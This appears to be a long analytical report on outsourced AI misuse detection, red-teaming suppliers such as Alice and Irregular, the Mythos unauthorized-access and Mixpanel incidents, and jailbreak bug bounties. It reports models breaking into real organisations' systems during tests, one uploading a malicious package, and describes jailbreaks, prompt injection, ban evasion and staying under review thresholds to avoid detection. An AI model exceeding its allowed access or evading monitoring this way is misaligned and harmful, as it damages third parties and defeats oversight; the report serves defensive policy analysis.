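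The customer's keys protect the stored copy, but the monitoring software has to work on readable text. While it does, the customer has to trust the developer's access controls and trust the developer to run only the program it promised. Tetali's talk covers two technologies that can reduce this dependence. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of the hardware, where even the machine's operator should not be able to inspect the data. Remote attestation gives an outsider cryptographic proof of which program is running there.

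This arrangement also limits what Anthropic can learn about misuse. According to Pogorelec, the company does not use EFS data to train its models or classifiers. Anthropic learned from the 832 accounts it banned, but it could not learn from an attack in a bank's logs unless the bank chose to share the details.

When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a Google-managed deployment, Amazon or Google operates the safeguards and the data stays in that company's cloud environment. Anthropic has in effect outsourced part of its detection to these companies, although both develop AI models that compete with Claude. The arrangement appeals to customers because they already trust their cloud provider with other data and don't need to approve a new vendor.

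### Stolen credentials

Having customers review flags should work well when someone has stolen a customer's credentials, because the customer wants to stop the attacker and may be paying the attacker's bill. Requests made with a stolen key can look ordinary one at a time, but the customer's security team can check whether the employee who normally uses the key was at work that day. The team can then cancel the key without waiting for Anthropic.

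A large customer can manage the workload. If the invented rates from the earlier example were monthly, a bank with 100,000 accounts would receive about 110 flags a month, of which 9 or 10 would be correct. Reviewing all the flags at ten minutes each would take about 18 hours.

A firm with 200 accounts would receive a false alarm about every five months and a genuine one less than once in four years. The work would take its staff little time, but they would get no practice, and after several false alarms they might not check a genuine one carefully. Gogia told CBINEWS that zero data retention moves the burden of investigating to the customer rather than removing it. Small customers could benefit from an outside security firm that handles alerts for many companies, if their own secrecy rules allow it.

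Another risk is that an attacker who has broken into the customer's cloud account might delete the conversations or the Safety Case before anyone reads them. When Anthropic keeps the logs, the attacker has to break into Anthropic too. A customer can reduce this risk by storing the logs in a separate account and blocking early deletion.

Customers also see only their own part of an attack. Suppose a criminal steals keys from ten companies and uses each one for a tenth of an operation. Each security team might find a few odd requests and cancel its key without realising how large the operation was. Anthropic says detection requires comparing data across accounts, but its announcement of EFS does not explain whether the system compares different customers' accounts. If it doesn't, Anthropic would have to reconstruct the operation from whatever the ten companies reported.

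### Wrongdoing inside the customer

The customer may be less eager to investigate when the suspect is one of its own employees. The security team still has good reason to pursue an employee who steals from the company. But if a salesperson uses Claude to break into a competitor's systems, confirming the misuse could expose the company to a lawsuit, while dismissing the flag as a false positive does it no harm unless someone else finds out.

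Customer review is weakest when the customer's management ordered the misuse. The studio behind the fake dating-app personas was a business whose owners knowingly ran the deception. If it had used EFS, any flag would have gone to them. The same would be true of a company that sells illegal surveillance.

OpenAI's system is better for these cases. OpenAI would receive the category and severity of the activity, and could suspend the studio without consulting it. Anthropic depends more on the customer's report, and does not explain in its announcement what it does if a customer ignores a flag or wrongly dismisses it. Either system can also miss the misuse. The kinds of misuse Anthropic names for EFS are hacking, biological weapons and stolen credentials, so a dating scam might never produce a flag.

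Anthropic's main protection is deciding which organisations are eligible. A large regulated bank is much less likely to be a criminal enterprise than an unknown app studio. But vetting happens before the customer does anything wrong, and a respectable company can still have a dishonest department. Privacy arrangements also attract people with something to hide. The life sciences platform that Anthropic investigated had used a zero data retention service to conceal content from Anthropic.

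Developers could make customer review more reliable without reading every flagged conversation. They could record each flag's category, severity and customer verdict, then look for customers that dismiss serious flags far more often than similar companies do. With a customer's advance agreement, they could also send realistic test cases to check whether the customer's security team investigates them properly.

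If a customer's answers seemed doubtful, the developer could call in an independent reviewer whom both sides had approved when they signed the contract. The reviewer would work under the customer's confidentiality rules and tell the developer only whether the misuse was real. This would be a small job for an outside supplier, but neither the developer nor the customer can do it well. The contract would have to forbid the customer from deleting the disputed conversations before the reviewer arrived.

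## Alice, a supplier that works for several developers

Alice is a company of about 400 people, most of them in Israel. It tests AI models for Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Cohere, a Canadian developer that builds models for businesses. These developers compete with each other, so a supplier in Alice's position can learn things from each that would help the others. It has to keep their secrets, and to tell them unwelcome things while depending on them for income.

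### From social media to AI models

Noam Schwartz and three co-founders started Alice in 2018 under the name ActiveFence. It helped social networks find extremist propaganda, fraud, disinformation and coordinated manipulation, according to Globes' *Israeli AI security co Alice raises $140m*. Its staff had to follow malicious groups across the web as they changed their methods to avoid detection. The company stored their findings in a database called Rabbit Hole, which Alice (2026) describes as the world's largest dataset of real attacks and harmful content. Outsiders cannot check this claim because the database is private.

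Alice got its first AI work from Cohere in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely known, according to The Next Web's *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship*. Larger customers followed. Grove Ventures' *Alice Rebrands From ActiveFence to Become Core Safety Layer for AI*, an investor's summary of an interview with Schwartz, attributes the company's move into model security to demand from platforms such as Amazon and TikTok. The company took the name Alice in January 2026.

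On August 25, 2026, Alice announced that it had raised $140 million in a round led by the investment firm Apax Digital, bringing its total funding to $280 million. Alice did not publish a valuation, but Schwartz told Bloomberg that the company was worth close to $1 billion, while Israeli newspapers put the figure at $700 million to $800 million. Alice's yearly revenue is approaching $100 million, and its AI business has grown more than 500% in two years. The announcement does not separate revenue from AI developers from that of other customers, so it is hard to tell how badly losing one developer would hurt Alice.

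Alice says it works with eight of the ten leading AI developers. Its announcement names Anthropic, Google and Cohere, and Alice's *Case Studies* adds several customers of other kinds:

| Customer | Work Alice describes |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Attacking the Nova Premier model before release and comparing it with competitors |
| Cohere | Attacking models before release and supplying labelled examples of harmful prompts |
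| Black Forest Labs, which makes image models | Attacking new models as part of each release |
| Lovable, which sells a tool for building websites with AI | Attacking the product and advising on its rules |
| Niantic, which makes augmented reality games | Threat intelligence |
| The Trevor Project, which runs crisis services for LGBTQ youth | Automated moderation |

Several of these customers let Alice quote their staff by name, which is good evidence that they bought the service and were pleased with it. The quotes don't show much about how well Alice's work compares with anyone else's, because companies don't publish quotes from dissatisfied customers on their websites.

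### Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

Alice does different work for developers and for the businesses that use their models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alice raises $140M as its AI security business grows more than 500%* (2026). Before a developer releases a model, Alice's researchers attack it with malicious prompts and tasks for AI agents. They look for jailbreaks and for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. After the release, Alice's customers are businesses that have built something with the model.

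A bank with a customer service chatbot could buy WonderFence, which blocks harmful prompts before they reach the model and harmful answers before they reach the user. It could also buy WonderCheck, which, according to Alice, keeps attacking the chatbot to find weaknesses that appear after an update.

WonderFence examines what real users type, but it does so for the bank, not for a model developer. In its announcement, Alice describes its work on Anthropic's and Google's models as testing before release, and does not mention access to those developers' usage logs. So although Alice is probably the best-known supplier in this business, it mostly helps developers prepare for misuse rather than detect it.

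WonderFence can even reduce what a developer sees. If it blocks a malicious prompt before it reaches Claude, the prompt will not appear in Anthropic's logs. The bank is safer, but Anthropic does not learn that someone is trying to write malware through the bank's chatbot, and that person can try another company's chatbot next. Alice might recognise them there if the second company is also a customer and both companies' contracts let Alice compare their traffic.

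Eric Levine of Apax Digital described Alice's defences as a loop. Attacks seen in the wild shape the tests, the tests shape the guardrails, and "model behavior in production feeds back into both". If this is accurate, businesses' live traffic helps Alice write the tests it sells to developers. Levine is an investor giving a one-sentence sales pitch, and we can't tell from it whether Alice stores customers' prompts or only notes that a new trick exists. A bank that refused to let Anthropic keep its conversations for 30 days would want to ask Alice whether it keeps them.

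### Other suppliers that developers use

Irregular, a Tel Aviv company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and that the company raised $80 million in September 2025 at a valuation of $450 million. Google also uses Irregular, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026).

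Chatterbox Labs tested Amazon's Nova models while Amazon was still building them, which can reveal problems when they are easier to fix. The main account of this work is *Testing GenAI models alongside model builds*, by Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues. Two of the four authors worked for Chatterbox and the other two for Amazon, so the paper is not an independent assessment.

Gray Swan, another security company, runs a contest with $300,000 in prizes for people who can jailbreak leading developers' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

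All these companies mainly test models. TaskUs and Accenture, the moderation firms on OpenAI's register, do work closer to misuse detection because their staff review content from real users. The advantages and conflicts of a shared supplier apply to both kinds of work, but the privacy risks are much greater in reviewing user content.

### What a developer gains from a shared supplier

A supplier with several clients can notice a pattern that each client sees only once. Suppose that each of five developers has a 20% chance of spotting a new fraud technique in its first month (an invented figure). Someone who could see all five would have a

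1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

chance, if the developers' chances are independent. The gain would be smaller in practice, since a technique that is hard for one developer to spot is probably hard for the others too. But it could still matter in cases like the connected influence operations that OpenAI and Anthropic had each seen only in part.

Alice can't offer all of this without the developers' logs, but it can recognize tricks it has seen elsewhere. People who learned to disguise banned phrases on a social network may try the same disguises on a chatbot, and Alice has been collecting such disguises since 2018.

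A developer may also outsource because it lacks expertise in some languages. Cohere's models support more than 100, and its head of AI safety, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, was particularly worried about misuse in languages outside the Romance family. According to Alice's *Strengthening Model Safety with Advanced, Multilingual Red Teaming* (2026), she did not have the time or staff to build expertise in so many languages and kinds of abuse. Alice supplied harmful prompts with expert labels, which Cohere used to train its models. Goldfarb-Tarrant said that within three months Cohere had cut its "time to mitigation" by 38%. The case study does not give the original time, so the reduction could be hours or weeks.

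Cohere also uses Alice's data to evaluate its models. If the training and test prompts are too similar, a model will do better on the tests than against a real attacker. Alice and Cohere can prevent this by keeping some material out of training, but this is easy to get wrong when the training and test prompts come from the same database.

Alice's *Meet the world's most powerful adversarial intelligence engine* advertises coverage of more than 120 languages. With about 400 employees, including salespeople and engineers, Alice can hardly have many specialists in each. It may also use freelancers or software. A developer worried about election manipulation in Ethiopia should therefore ask who will judge the Amharic posts and how well they know the country's politics. Organisations with such local knowledge provided the tip about the Central African radio station.

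A shared supplier can also cover sudden surges with fewer staff than its clients would need separately. Suppose, again with invented figures, that five developers each need 20 reviewers in a normal month and 60 in a bad one. If each hires for its own worst month, they need 300 reviewers between them. A supplier that serves all five and expects no more than two to have a bad month at once needs only 3 × 20 + 2 × 60 = 180. But if a new jailbreak works on everyone's models in the same week, the supplier would be 120 reviewers short and would have to decide which client to help first. Each developer's contract should therefore guarantee it a minimum number of reviewers.

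Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" at OpenAI that could not keep up with disturbing material among millions of ChatGPT messages. One former member felt as though she read people's diaries for a living.

Alice's slogan for Rabbit Hole is "We've seen the worst, so you don't have to." This is partly true, because if one specialist labels an abusive image and every client uses the label to block copies, fewer people have to look at it. But when a developer hires outside reviewers to read new conversations, the same number of people read them. The supplier's employees suffer the distress instead of the developer's, and they may have lower pay and less support. A developer that cares about its own staff's health should care as much about theirs.

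When more developers rely on one supplier, its mistakes affect more of them. If Rabbit Hole has little material on some kind of fraud, eight developers may all fail to test for it. In May 2026 Irregular, another supplier, left test machines connected to the internet although the models' instructions described a closed simulation. As a result, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems. One of Anthropic's models uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python code, and 15 real systems ran it. It is unlikely that four unconnected suppliers would have made the same mistake in the same month.

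### Competitors' secrets

A tester's findings are in effect a list of ways to break a product. Alice holds such lists for several competing developers, so a careless employee or a hacker who got into its systems could do a lot of damage. The developers also have to trust Alice not to let one client benefit improperly from what Alice learned about another.

Keeping each developer's results confidential is hard because much of what developers pay Alice for is what it learns from its other clients. Suppose Alice discovers while testing Google's model that a certain kind of role-play gets past its safeguards. When Alice tests Claude the following week, its staff will naturally try the same role-play. Anthropic benefits and Google loses nothing, provided that nobody learns where the idea came from. But Google's lawyers could reasonably say that Alice had used Google's confidential results.

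The contract should settle in advance whether the supplier can reuse what it learns from one client. It could let the supplier use a technique with other clients after a fixed period for repairs, without naming the client on whose model it was found. The supplier would have to keep each client's prompts, scores and descriptions of safeguards separate. A developer that won't share its experience even on these terms can still hire the supplier for its skills, but it should not expect to benefit from other clients' experience.

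A supplier's ownership can also change. Red Hat, which belongs to IBM, says it bought Chatterbox Labs in late 2025. Chatterbox Labs was independent when Amazon chose it to test Nova, but it now has a parent that develops its own models. Alice's new shareholders include Samsung and SentinelOne, a security company that sells to some of the same customers. Shareholders do not normally read client files, and Apax receives the board seat. Still, a developer would be wise to reserve the right to end the contract and have its data deleted if a competitor buys the supplier.

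### Reporting on a paying client

Amazon hired Alice to test Nova Premier, then its most capable model, before release. Alice's experts tested it by hand across eight categories, including safety, fairness and privacy, and compared it with other developers' models. Alice's *Validate Model Safety and Benchmark Against Competitors for Responsible Deployment* (2026) calls the company an "independent third-party red teamer" and reports that Nova Premier was safer than its competitors.

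The result may be correct. Alice says the evaluations were blind, which should have reduced any temptation to favour the client, and that its testers also found weaknesses. But the case study gives no scores and does not name the competing models, so readers cannot check the ranking. If any of the models came from Anthropic, Google or Cohere, Alice was also ranking its other customers. Alice also decided what to put on its website, and it would probably not have published a case study about a client whose model came last.

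A supplier is much less tempted to go easy on a client that wants private advice. Cohere was paying to hear about its weaknesses, and a tester that found none would have looked like a waste of money. The temptation is stronger when the findings will reach someone else, such as customers, regulators or the press, or when they could delay a release.

Testers can depend on developers even when no money is involved. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that developers give outsiders access to unreleased models voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. A tester who complains about this risks getting no access to the next model.

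Irregular's conduct after its mistake shows how much of the disclosure a supplier may leave to its clients. Irregular told the four developers about the mistake in late July. Anthropic made its cases public on July 30, and OpenAI and Meta followed within about a week. On August 7, Irregular said that the three known cases had the same cause but declined to say whether other clients were affected, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) documents that Google did not confirm until mid-September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems.

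So Irregular had already told Google about its case when it declined to answer. Irregular explained in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had timed its own report to follow its customers' statements, "out of respect for their respective processes". Letting clients speak first is reasonable for a few days, because they have to warn the victims and may know more about what their models did, but a delay of seven weeks is harder to defend. A contract could set a date after which the supplier may describe an incident even if the client has said nothing.

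Alice has confidentiality obligations too. Schwartz declined to tell Bloomberg which models Alice tests for its clients. Alice publishes criticism of some products, including a white paper on a prompt injection weakness in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, but Perplexity does not appear in Alice's case studies. Outsiders cannot tell whether Alice has found equally serious problems in its clients' products, or whether its contracts would allow it to publish them.

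In public, Alice has a commercial incentive to exaggerate the risks of AI, because it sells guardrails and benefits when businesses believe that models are dangerous without them. In November 2026 it reported that half of all outputs in its test of 14 image models were unsafe. Alice had designed the test's 1,510 prompts to provoke unsafe images, so the figure does not measure how often ordinary users' images are unsafe. A supplier can thus have reasons to understate the risks of a client's model and to exaggerate the risks of AI in general.

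Schwartz has not always done the latter. After the incidents in which AI agents reached outside organisations, he blamed human error and poor guardrails, and said he did not expect models to be "running around and hacking people anytime soon". That was more restrained than some coverage, although his company is paid to fix poor guardrails.

### The cost of an unwelcome report

A contract can discourage frankness even when nobody intends to deceive. In an invented example, a supplier has a one-year, $2 million contract with a developer and hopes to renew it. Shortly before the developer publishes a summary of the supplier's work, the supplier finds that the developer's safeguards miss a common type of fraud.

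The supplier thinks there is a 10% chance that a frank report would lose it the $2 million renewal, an expected loss of $200,000. If it plays the problem down, there is a 2% chance that the fraud becomes known, the developer blames the supplier and the contract ends, an expected loss of $40,000. The expected loss from a frank report is therefore $160,000 higher.

The supplier can save this money without lying, by calling the weakness "moderate" instead of "serious", testing a few easier cases to improve the average, or putting the finding in an appendix.

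Different terms change the sums:

| Terms | Expected cost of a frank report | Expected cost of playing it down |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract | 10% × $2m = $200,000 | 2% × $2m = $40,000 |
| Three-year contract, problem found early | 3% × $6m = $180,000 | 2% × $6m = $120,000 |
| Three-year contract, problem found just before renewal | 10% × $6m = $600,000 | 2% × $6m = $120,000 |
| One-year contract, second firm repeats some tests | 10% × $2m = $200,000 | 12% × $2m = $240,000 |
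| One-year contract, supplier may publish | 20% × $2m = $400,000 | 4% × $2m = $80,000 |
| One-year contract, all results published on a fixed date | 5% × $2m = $100,000 | 8% × $2m = $160,000 |

A longer contract helps at first, if the developer cannot cancel it over an unwelcome finding. The developer has time to fix the problem and forget its annoyance, so in the example the chance of losing the renewal falls to 3%. But the next renewal is now worth $6 million, so a supplier that finds a problem in the final month risks losing much more than under the one-year contract. The developer could reduce this effect by deciding on renewal well before the last round of tests.

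Independent checks work better in this example because they make it riskier to hide a problem. The second firm does not have to repeat every test, as long as the supplier cannot predict which ones it will repeat. Amazon had Nemesys Insights and METR review its Nova Premier results (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025). A reviewer that the developer selects may also want to be selected again, so a check is more useful if someone else chooses the reviewer.

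Letting the supplier choose whether to publish its results could make matters worse, because the developer may treat publication as a hostile act, and the supplier will then have a strong reason never to publish. A rule that all results are published on a fixed date avoids this, since the developer agreed to publication when it signed and cannot blame the supplier for the decision. It also lets outsiders check the results. The rule would need an exception, with a deadline, for details that would help attackers.

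The table leaves out the supplier's reputation with other clients, which may be the best argument for a large shared supplier. If it has eight clients paying $2 million each and a scandal would drive all of them away, playing the problem down has an expected cost of 2% × $16 million = $320,000. Frankness is then cheaper even under the ordinary one-year contract. But this holds only if people are likely to discover the failure and the other clients want a frank supplier. Clients that mainly want a favourable report to show their customers might prefer a supplier that plays problems down. Experience with paid auditors in other industries is a better guide than invented probabilities to which effect is stronger.

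## Contractor access and the Claude Mythos incident

Hiring a supplier also creates a security risk, because anyone who gets into its accounts or files can reach whatever the developer has shared with it. Anthropic and OpenAI each had an incident of this kind between November 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic's supplier evaluated models and OpenAI's measured how people used a website, so neither supplier's job was to detect misuse.

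### Unauthorised access to Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses that the company decided not to release it to the public. It gave access to about a dozen large partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to around 40 other organisations, so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool.

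Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source, but it also saw screenshots and a live demonstration. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group found the model by combining a contractor's login with details leaked from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

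The contractor was a member of the forum and worked for a company that evaluates Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* says only that this person was apparently involved "at least in part". It is unclear whether the contractor knowingly let the others in.

Anthropic confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and told CBS News, in *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, that it had not detected any breach beyond that environment. These statements did not address the contractor's role, how long the access had lasted, or the source's claim that the group could also use other unreleased models. Anthropic does not appear to have published findings from its investigation. Without them,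 it is hard to draw practical lessons, because stronger login security would help against a stolen password but much less against an employee who chose to share one.

The group avoided hacking tasks, reportedly to escape detection. If so, a classifier looking for hacking would have found nothing in the group's conversations, and Anthropic would have had to detect the group by noticing that unauthorized people were using the login. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic has not said whether it had noticed anything by then.

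David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He made the point to Fortune, in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (2026). Suppose that each authorised person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing or losing a login in a given year. With 2,000 people, the chance of at least one leak is

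1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%,

but with 50 people it is only about 5%. Lindner also said that China must already have the model. That was a guess. If hobbyists could get in, a government might have too, but there is no public evidence that one did.

Developers have their own security failures. Fortune first learned that Mythos existed because Anthropic left details about the model in a publicly accessible database. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), outside researchers used an AI agent in October 2026 to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. The researchers reached Slack messages and details of employees' pay, but Anthropic said they had not reached customers' conversations. Outsourcing does not remove this risk, because the developer usually still holds the logs.

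### The Mixpanel breach

Mixpanel provided analytics for the website where businesses and programmers manage their access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) reports that Mixpanel learned on November 9, 2025 that an attacker had got into its systems and exported data. Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* reports that the company detected a text-message phishing campaign on November 8. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected dataset on November 25, 16 days after OpenAI says Mixpanel learned of the breach.

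The data could include users' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers, operating systems, referring websites, and user or organisation IDs. It did not include conversations, API requests, passwords, API keys or payment details. Jake Moore of the security company ESET pointed out in ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach* that an attacker could still use the data to write a convincing phishing message.

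OpenAI published its account the day after it received the dataset. It stopped using Mixpanel, began notifying the people affected, expanded its security reviews of other suppliers and raised its requirements for them. In December it clarified that the breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help requests or logged in to the developer website. It said it had notified them at the same time as everyone else.

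Moore praised OpenAI for acting quickly. It did so from November 25, but before then it depended on Mixpanel. Mixpanel had told OpenAI that it was investigating, but OpenAI could not work out exactly whom to warn until it had a copy of the exported data. A supplier also has a commercial reason to play down its own breach, just as it may have one to play down a client's weaknesses.

### Why misuse detection raises the stakes

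A supplier that reviewed flagged conversations would hold much more sensitive material than Mixpanel did. Flagged conversations tend to be about violence, sex, drugs, weapons and hacking. Most of the users may be innocent, but a novelist researching a murder or a patient asking about an overdose would not want a stranger to read the conversation. Anyone who stole the review queue could find blackmail material without searching through millions of ordinary requests.

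The supplier might also know the names of suspects. If a foreign intelligence service learned that a developer was watching one of its operators, it could move the operator to new accounts before the developer finished investigating. A 16-day delay would give it plenty of time. A leaked list could ruin the reputation of someone the classifier had flagged by mistake. Investigators' notes may also name intended victims, as in the Russian espionage case.

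Finally, reviewers need some idea of what triggers a flag. An attacker who knew that five refused requests in an hour led to a review could stop after four. A developer can change such a rule after a leak, but it may not learn of the leak for weeks, and a new rule takes time to test. The developer could withhold the exact rules and scores and ask reviewers only whether a conversation breaks its policies. But reviewers would then be less able to explain why a classifier keeps making the same mistake, and someone who saw enough flags could still work out many of the rules.

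### Adapting RUSI's framework

In May 2026, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, published *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The framework draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, and Google supported the work. It is meant for companies and researchers that evaluate closed models, so it mostly concerns threats to the model itself.

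The framework covers seven risks. Someone might steal the model, learn enough to rebuild it, alter it or bypass its safeguards. Someone might also expose sensitive information by accident, an attacker might obtain an evaluator's login, or access might continue after it should have ended. Hurel and colleagues say the last two can make the others worse. They also warn that seemingly low-risk access can help an attacker do something more serious. The Mythos case is a good example, if the reports about the Mercor data are right.

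The framework's scale of access is less useful for misuse detection. At the lowest level, an evaluator can send prompts and see the answers, and at the highest can inspect the model's weights and training data. A misuse reviewer does not need to use the model at all, so would fall below the bottom of this scale while reading users' most private conversations. A developer would need a separate scale for access to logs, perhaps like this one:

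| Reviewer's access | What the reviewer could recognise | What someone with a stolen login could see |
|---|---|---|
| One flagged conversation | An obvious false positive or an openly malicious request | One conversation at a time |
| One account's history | A malicious task split into innocent-looking requests | Everything the developer has stored about one user's activity |
| A group of linked accounts | A campaign run through many accounts | Several suspects and the links between them |
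| A search of all logs | A kind of misuse that nobody had thought to look for | Any user's conversations |

RUSI's general principles are easier to apply to reviewers. They include giving people only the access their work requires, sharing as little data as possible, ending access on a set date and planning as though an attacker will get in. Most of these would cause reviewers to miss some misuse.

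### What each precaution costs

A developer can keep the conversations on its own systems and let the supplier's staff log in to read them but not download anything. An attacker who broke into the supplier's servers, as someone did at Mixpanel, would then find no stored conversations. OpenAI's outside moderators, by contrast, work on another supplier's platform.

If the developer keeps the data in-house, the supplier cannot easily compare the conversations with its own records of hacking groups and criminal forums, or with what it has seen at other developers. Those comparisons may be the main reason for hiring a threat intelligence firm. The supplier could instead send the developer a list of suspicious domains and file hashes to search for. That search would find exact matches, but the supplier's analysts could not notice that a suspect's phrasing or working habits resembled those of a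 group they had followed for years. Keeping the data in-house also would not stop someone with a valid login from accessing it.

Removing names, email addresses and other identifying details protects users even if a reviewer's login leaks. But people also reveal who they are in the text of their conversations, and software that removes such details will miss some. Suppose a long conversation contains 20 identifying details and the software catches each one independently with 98% probability. The chance of catching all 20 is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about a third of such conversations would still contain at least one.

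Redaction also makes attribution harder. A cautious redaction program might have removed the hashtags that led OpenAI from a Chinese official's account to public posts. Without account details, a reviewer cannot tell that a banned user has returned. A developer can limit this problem by replacing each phone number, device or payment card with the same code wherever it appears. The reviewer can then see that two accounts share a card without seeing its number. But the reviewer still cannot look up the owner or recognise a name from an earlier investigation, so someone at the developer has to do that.

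The developer could also assign reviewers one case at a time and prevent them from searching for others. At ten minutes per case, a reviewer can open 48 in an eight-hour day. Someone who used that reviewer's login at the same rate for 16 days would see 768 cases. That would still be a serious breach, but it is 7% of the 10,949 flags in the earlier invented example. The developer would have to enforce a daily limit, since a thief would not spend ten minutes reading each conversation.

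This precaution could cause reviewers to miss some of the largest operations. A reviewer with access to one account in the Alibaba-linked distillation campaign might have marked it harmless, and hundreds of colleagues could have made the same mistake with the others. Reviewers could ask the developer for access to related accounts, but they would first need a reason to suspect a connection, and each request would take an employee's time.

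Audit records, which show who opened which conversation and when, barely weaken detection, though a few reviewers may become reluctant to follow a hunch if they have to justify every extra conversation they open. The greater problem is that someone has to examine the records. Anthropic faced a similar problem with transcripts after the break-ins by Claude models during Irregular's tests. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the break-ins partly to "a failure of operational security".

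That search had missed some transcripts with internet access. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

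Audit records would be even harder to use against a leaker who behaved like a normal reviewer, as the Mythos group apparently tried to behave like normal users. A developer could make such a leak easier to detect by placing a few invented conversations in the queue, each containing an email address that appears nowhere else. If a message arrived at that address, the developer would know that someone had copied the conversation, and the audit record would show who had opened it. The invented cases would take only a few minutes of reviewers' time away from detecting misuse.

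Background checks can keep out some people who would sell what they read, but they can't identify an honest employee who will later lose a password. They also slow down hiring. Two of the main reasons for using a supplier are to add staff quickly and to cover more languages, and checks make both harder. If checks take six weeks, a supplier cannot add staff in the week a new jailbreak spreads, and it may struggle to find enough approved people who read Amharic or Tagalog.

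The supplier could keep extra approved reviewers in reserve, but every additional login increases the chance of a leak. The developer can reduce that risk by activating the reserve reviewers' accounts only when it needs them and closing them when the surge ends. It would lose some experience, since a malicious user who came back six months later might be reviewed by someone who had never seen the earlier case.

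## Bug bounties for weaknesses in safeguards

Participants in a bug bounty can prove that a jailbreak exists, but they cannot see other users' logs, so the developer has to find out whether anyone has used it to do harm. The developer can use the report to guide a search of its logs. In June 2026 a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. According to Kovacs, writing for SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model and found no evidence that anyone had got past its safeguards to obtain dangerous content. The researcher could not have done that review, and nobody outside Anthropic can check it.

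### From application to payment

OpenAI's bounty for weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse is a typical example. OpenAI turned it into an ongoing private programme in July (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience. Those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), join a private platform and look for a universal jailbreak. OpenAI pays $50,000 for one, twice the previous reward, and may pay a smaller amount for a partial success.

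OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) describes the previous round, in which a single prompt had to get answers to all five biosafety questions, starting from a new chat and without triggering moderation. Only the first person to do this would receive the full $25,000.

Anthropic's bounty for weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is also by invitation. It runs through HackerOne, a company that manages bounties for many clients. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced rewards of up to $25,000 for participants, who could attack classifiers before their release. The top reward has since risen to $45,000.

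On June 30, 2026, Anthropic announced a separate HackerOne programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. It is much more open but doesn't pay, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers.

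| Programme | Who may take part | Top reward | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and messages |
| Anthropic, weapons | Invited researchers | $45,000 | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, hacking with Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic |

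Participants need legal protection because their requests look like an attacker's. Anthropic, for example, offers it in its security bounty, which covers its software but excludes jailbreaks. The company promises not to take legal action against people who research in good faith and follow its rules. Researchers must not read or keep other people's data, and they must report any they find by accident. They must also use a special email address and label their requests, which helps Anthropic distinguish them from attackers. Anthropic alone decides whether a weakness exists and whether the researcher acted in good faith.

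OpenAI also has a public Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026. It excludes jailbreaks but covers attacks that hijack another person's AI agent and ways to evade a ban (OpenAI, 2026). The Tumbler Ridge attacker evaded a ban with a second ChatGPT account. A participant who reported a way of doing this could help OpenAI prevent it, but could not have told OpenAI that the attacker was using it.

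### What the bounties have found

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the best-documented bounty, which is already old. In it, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

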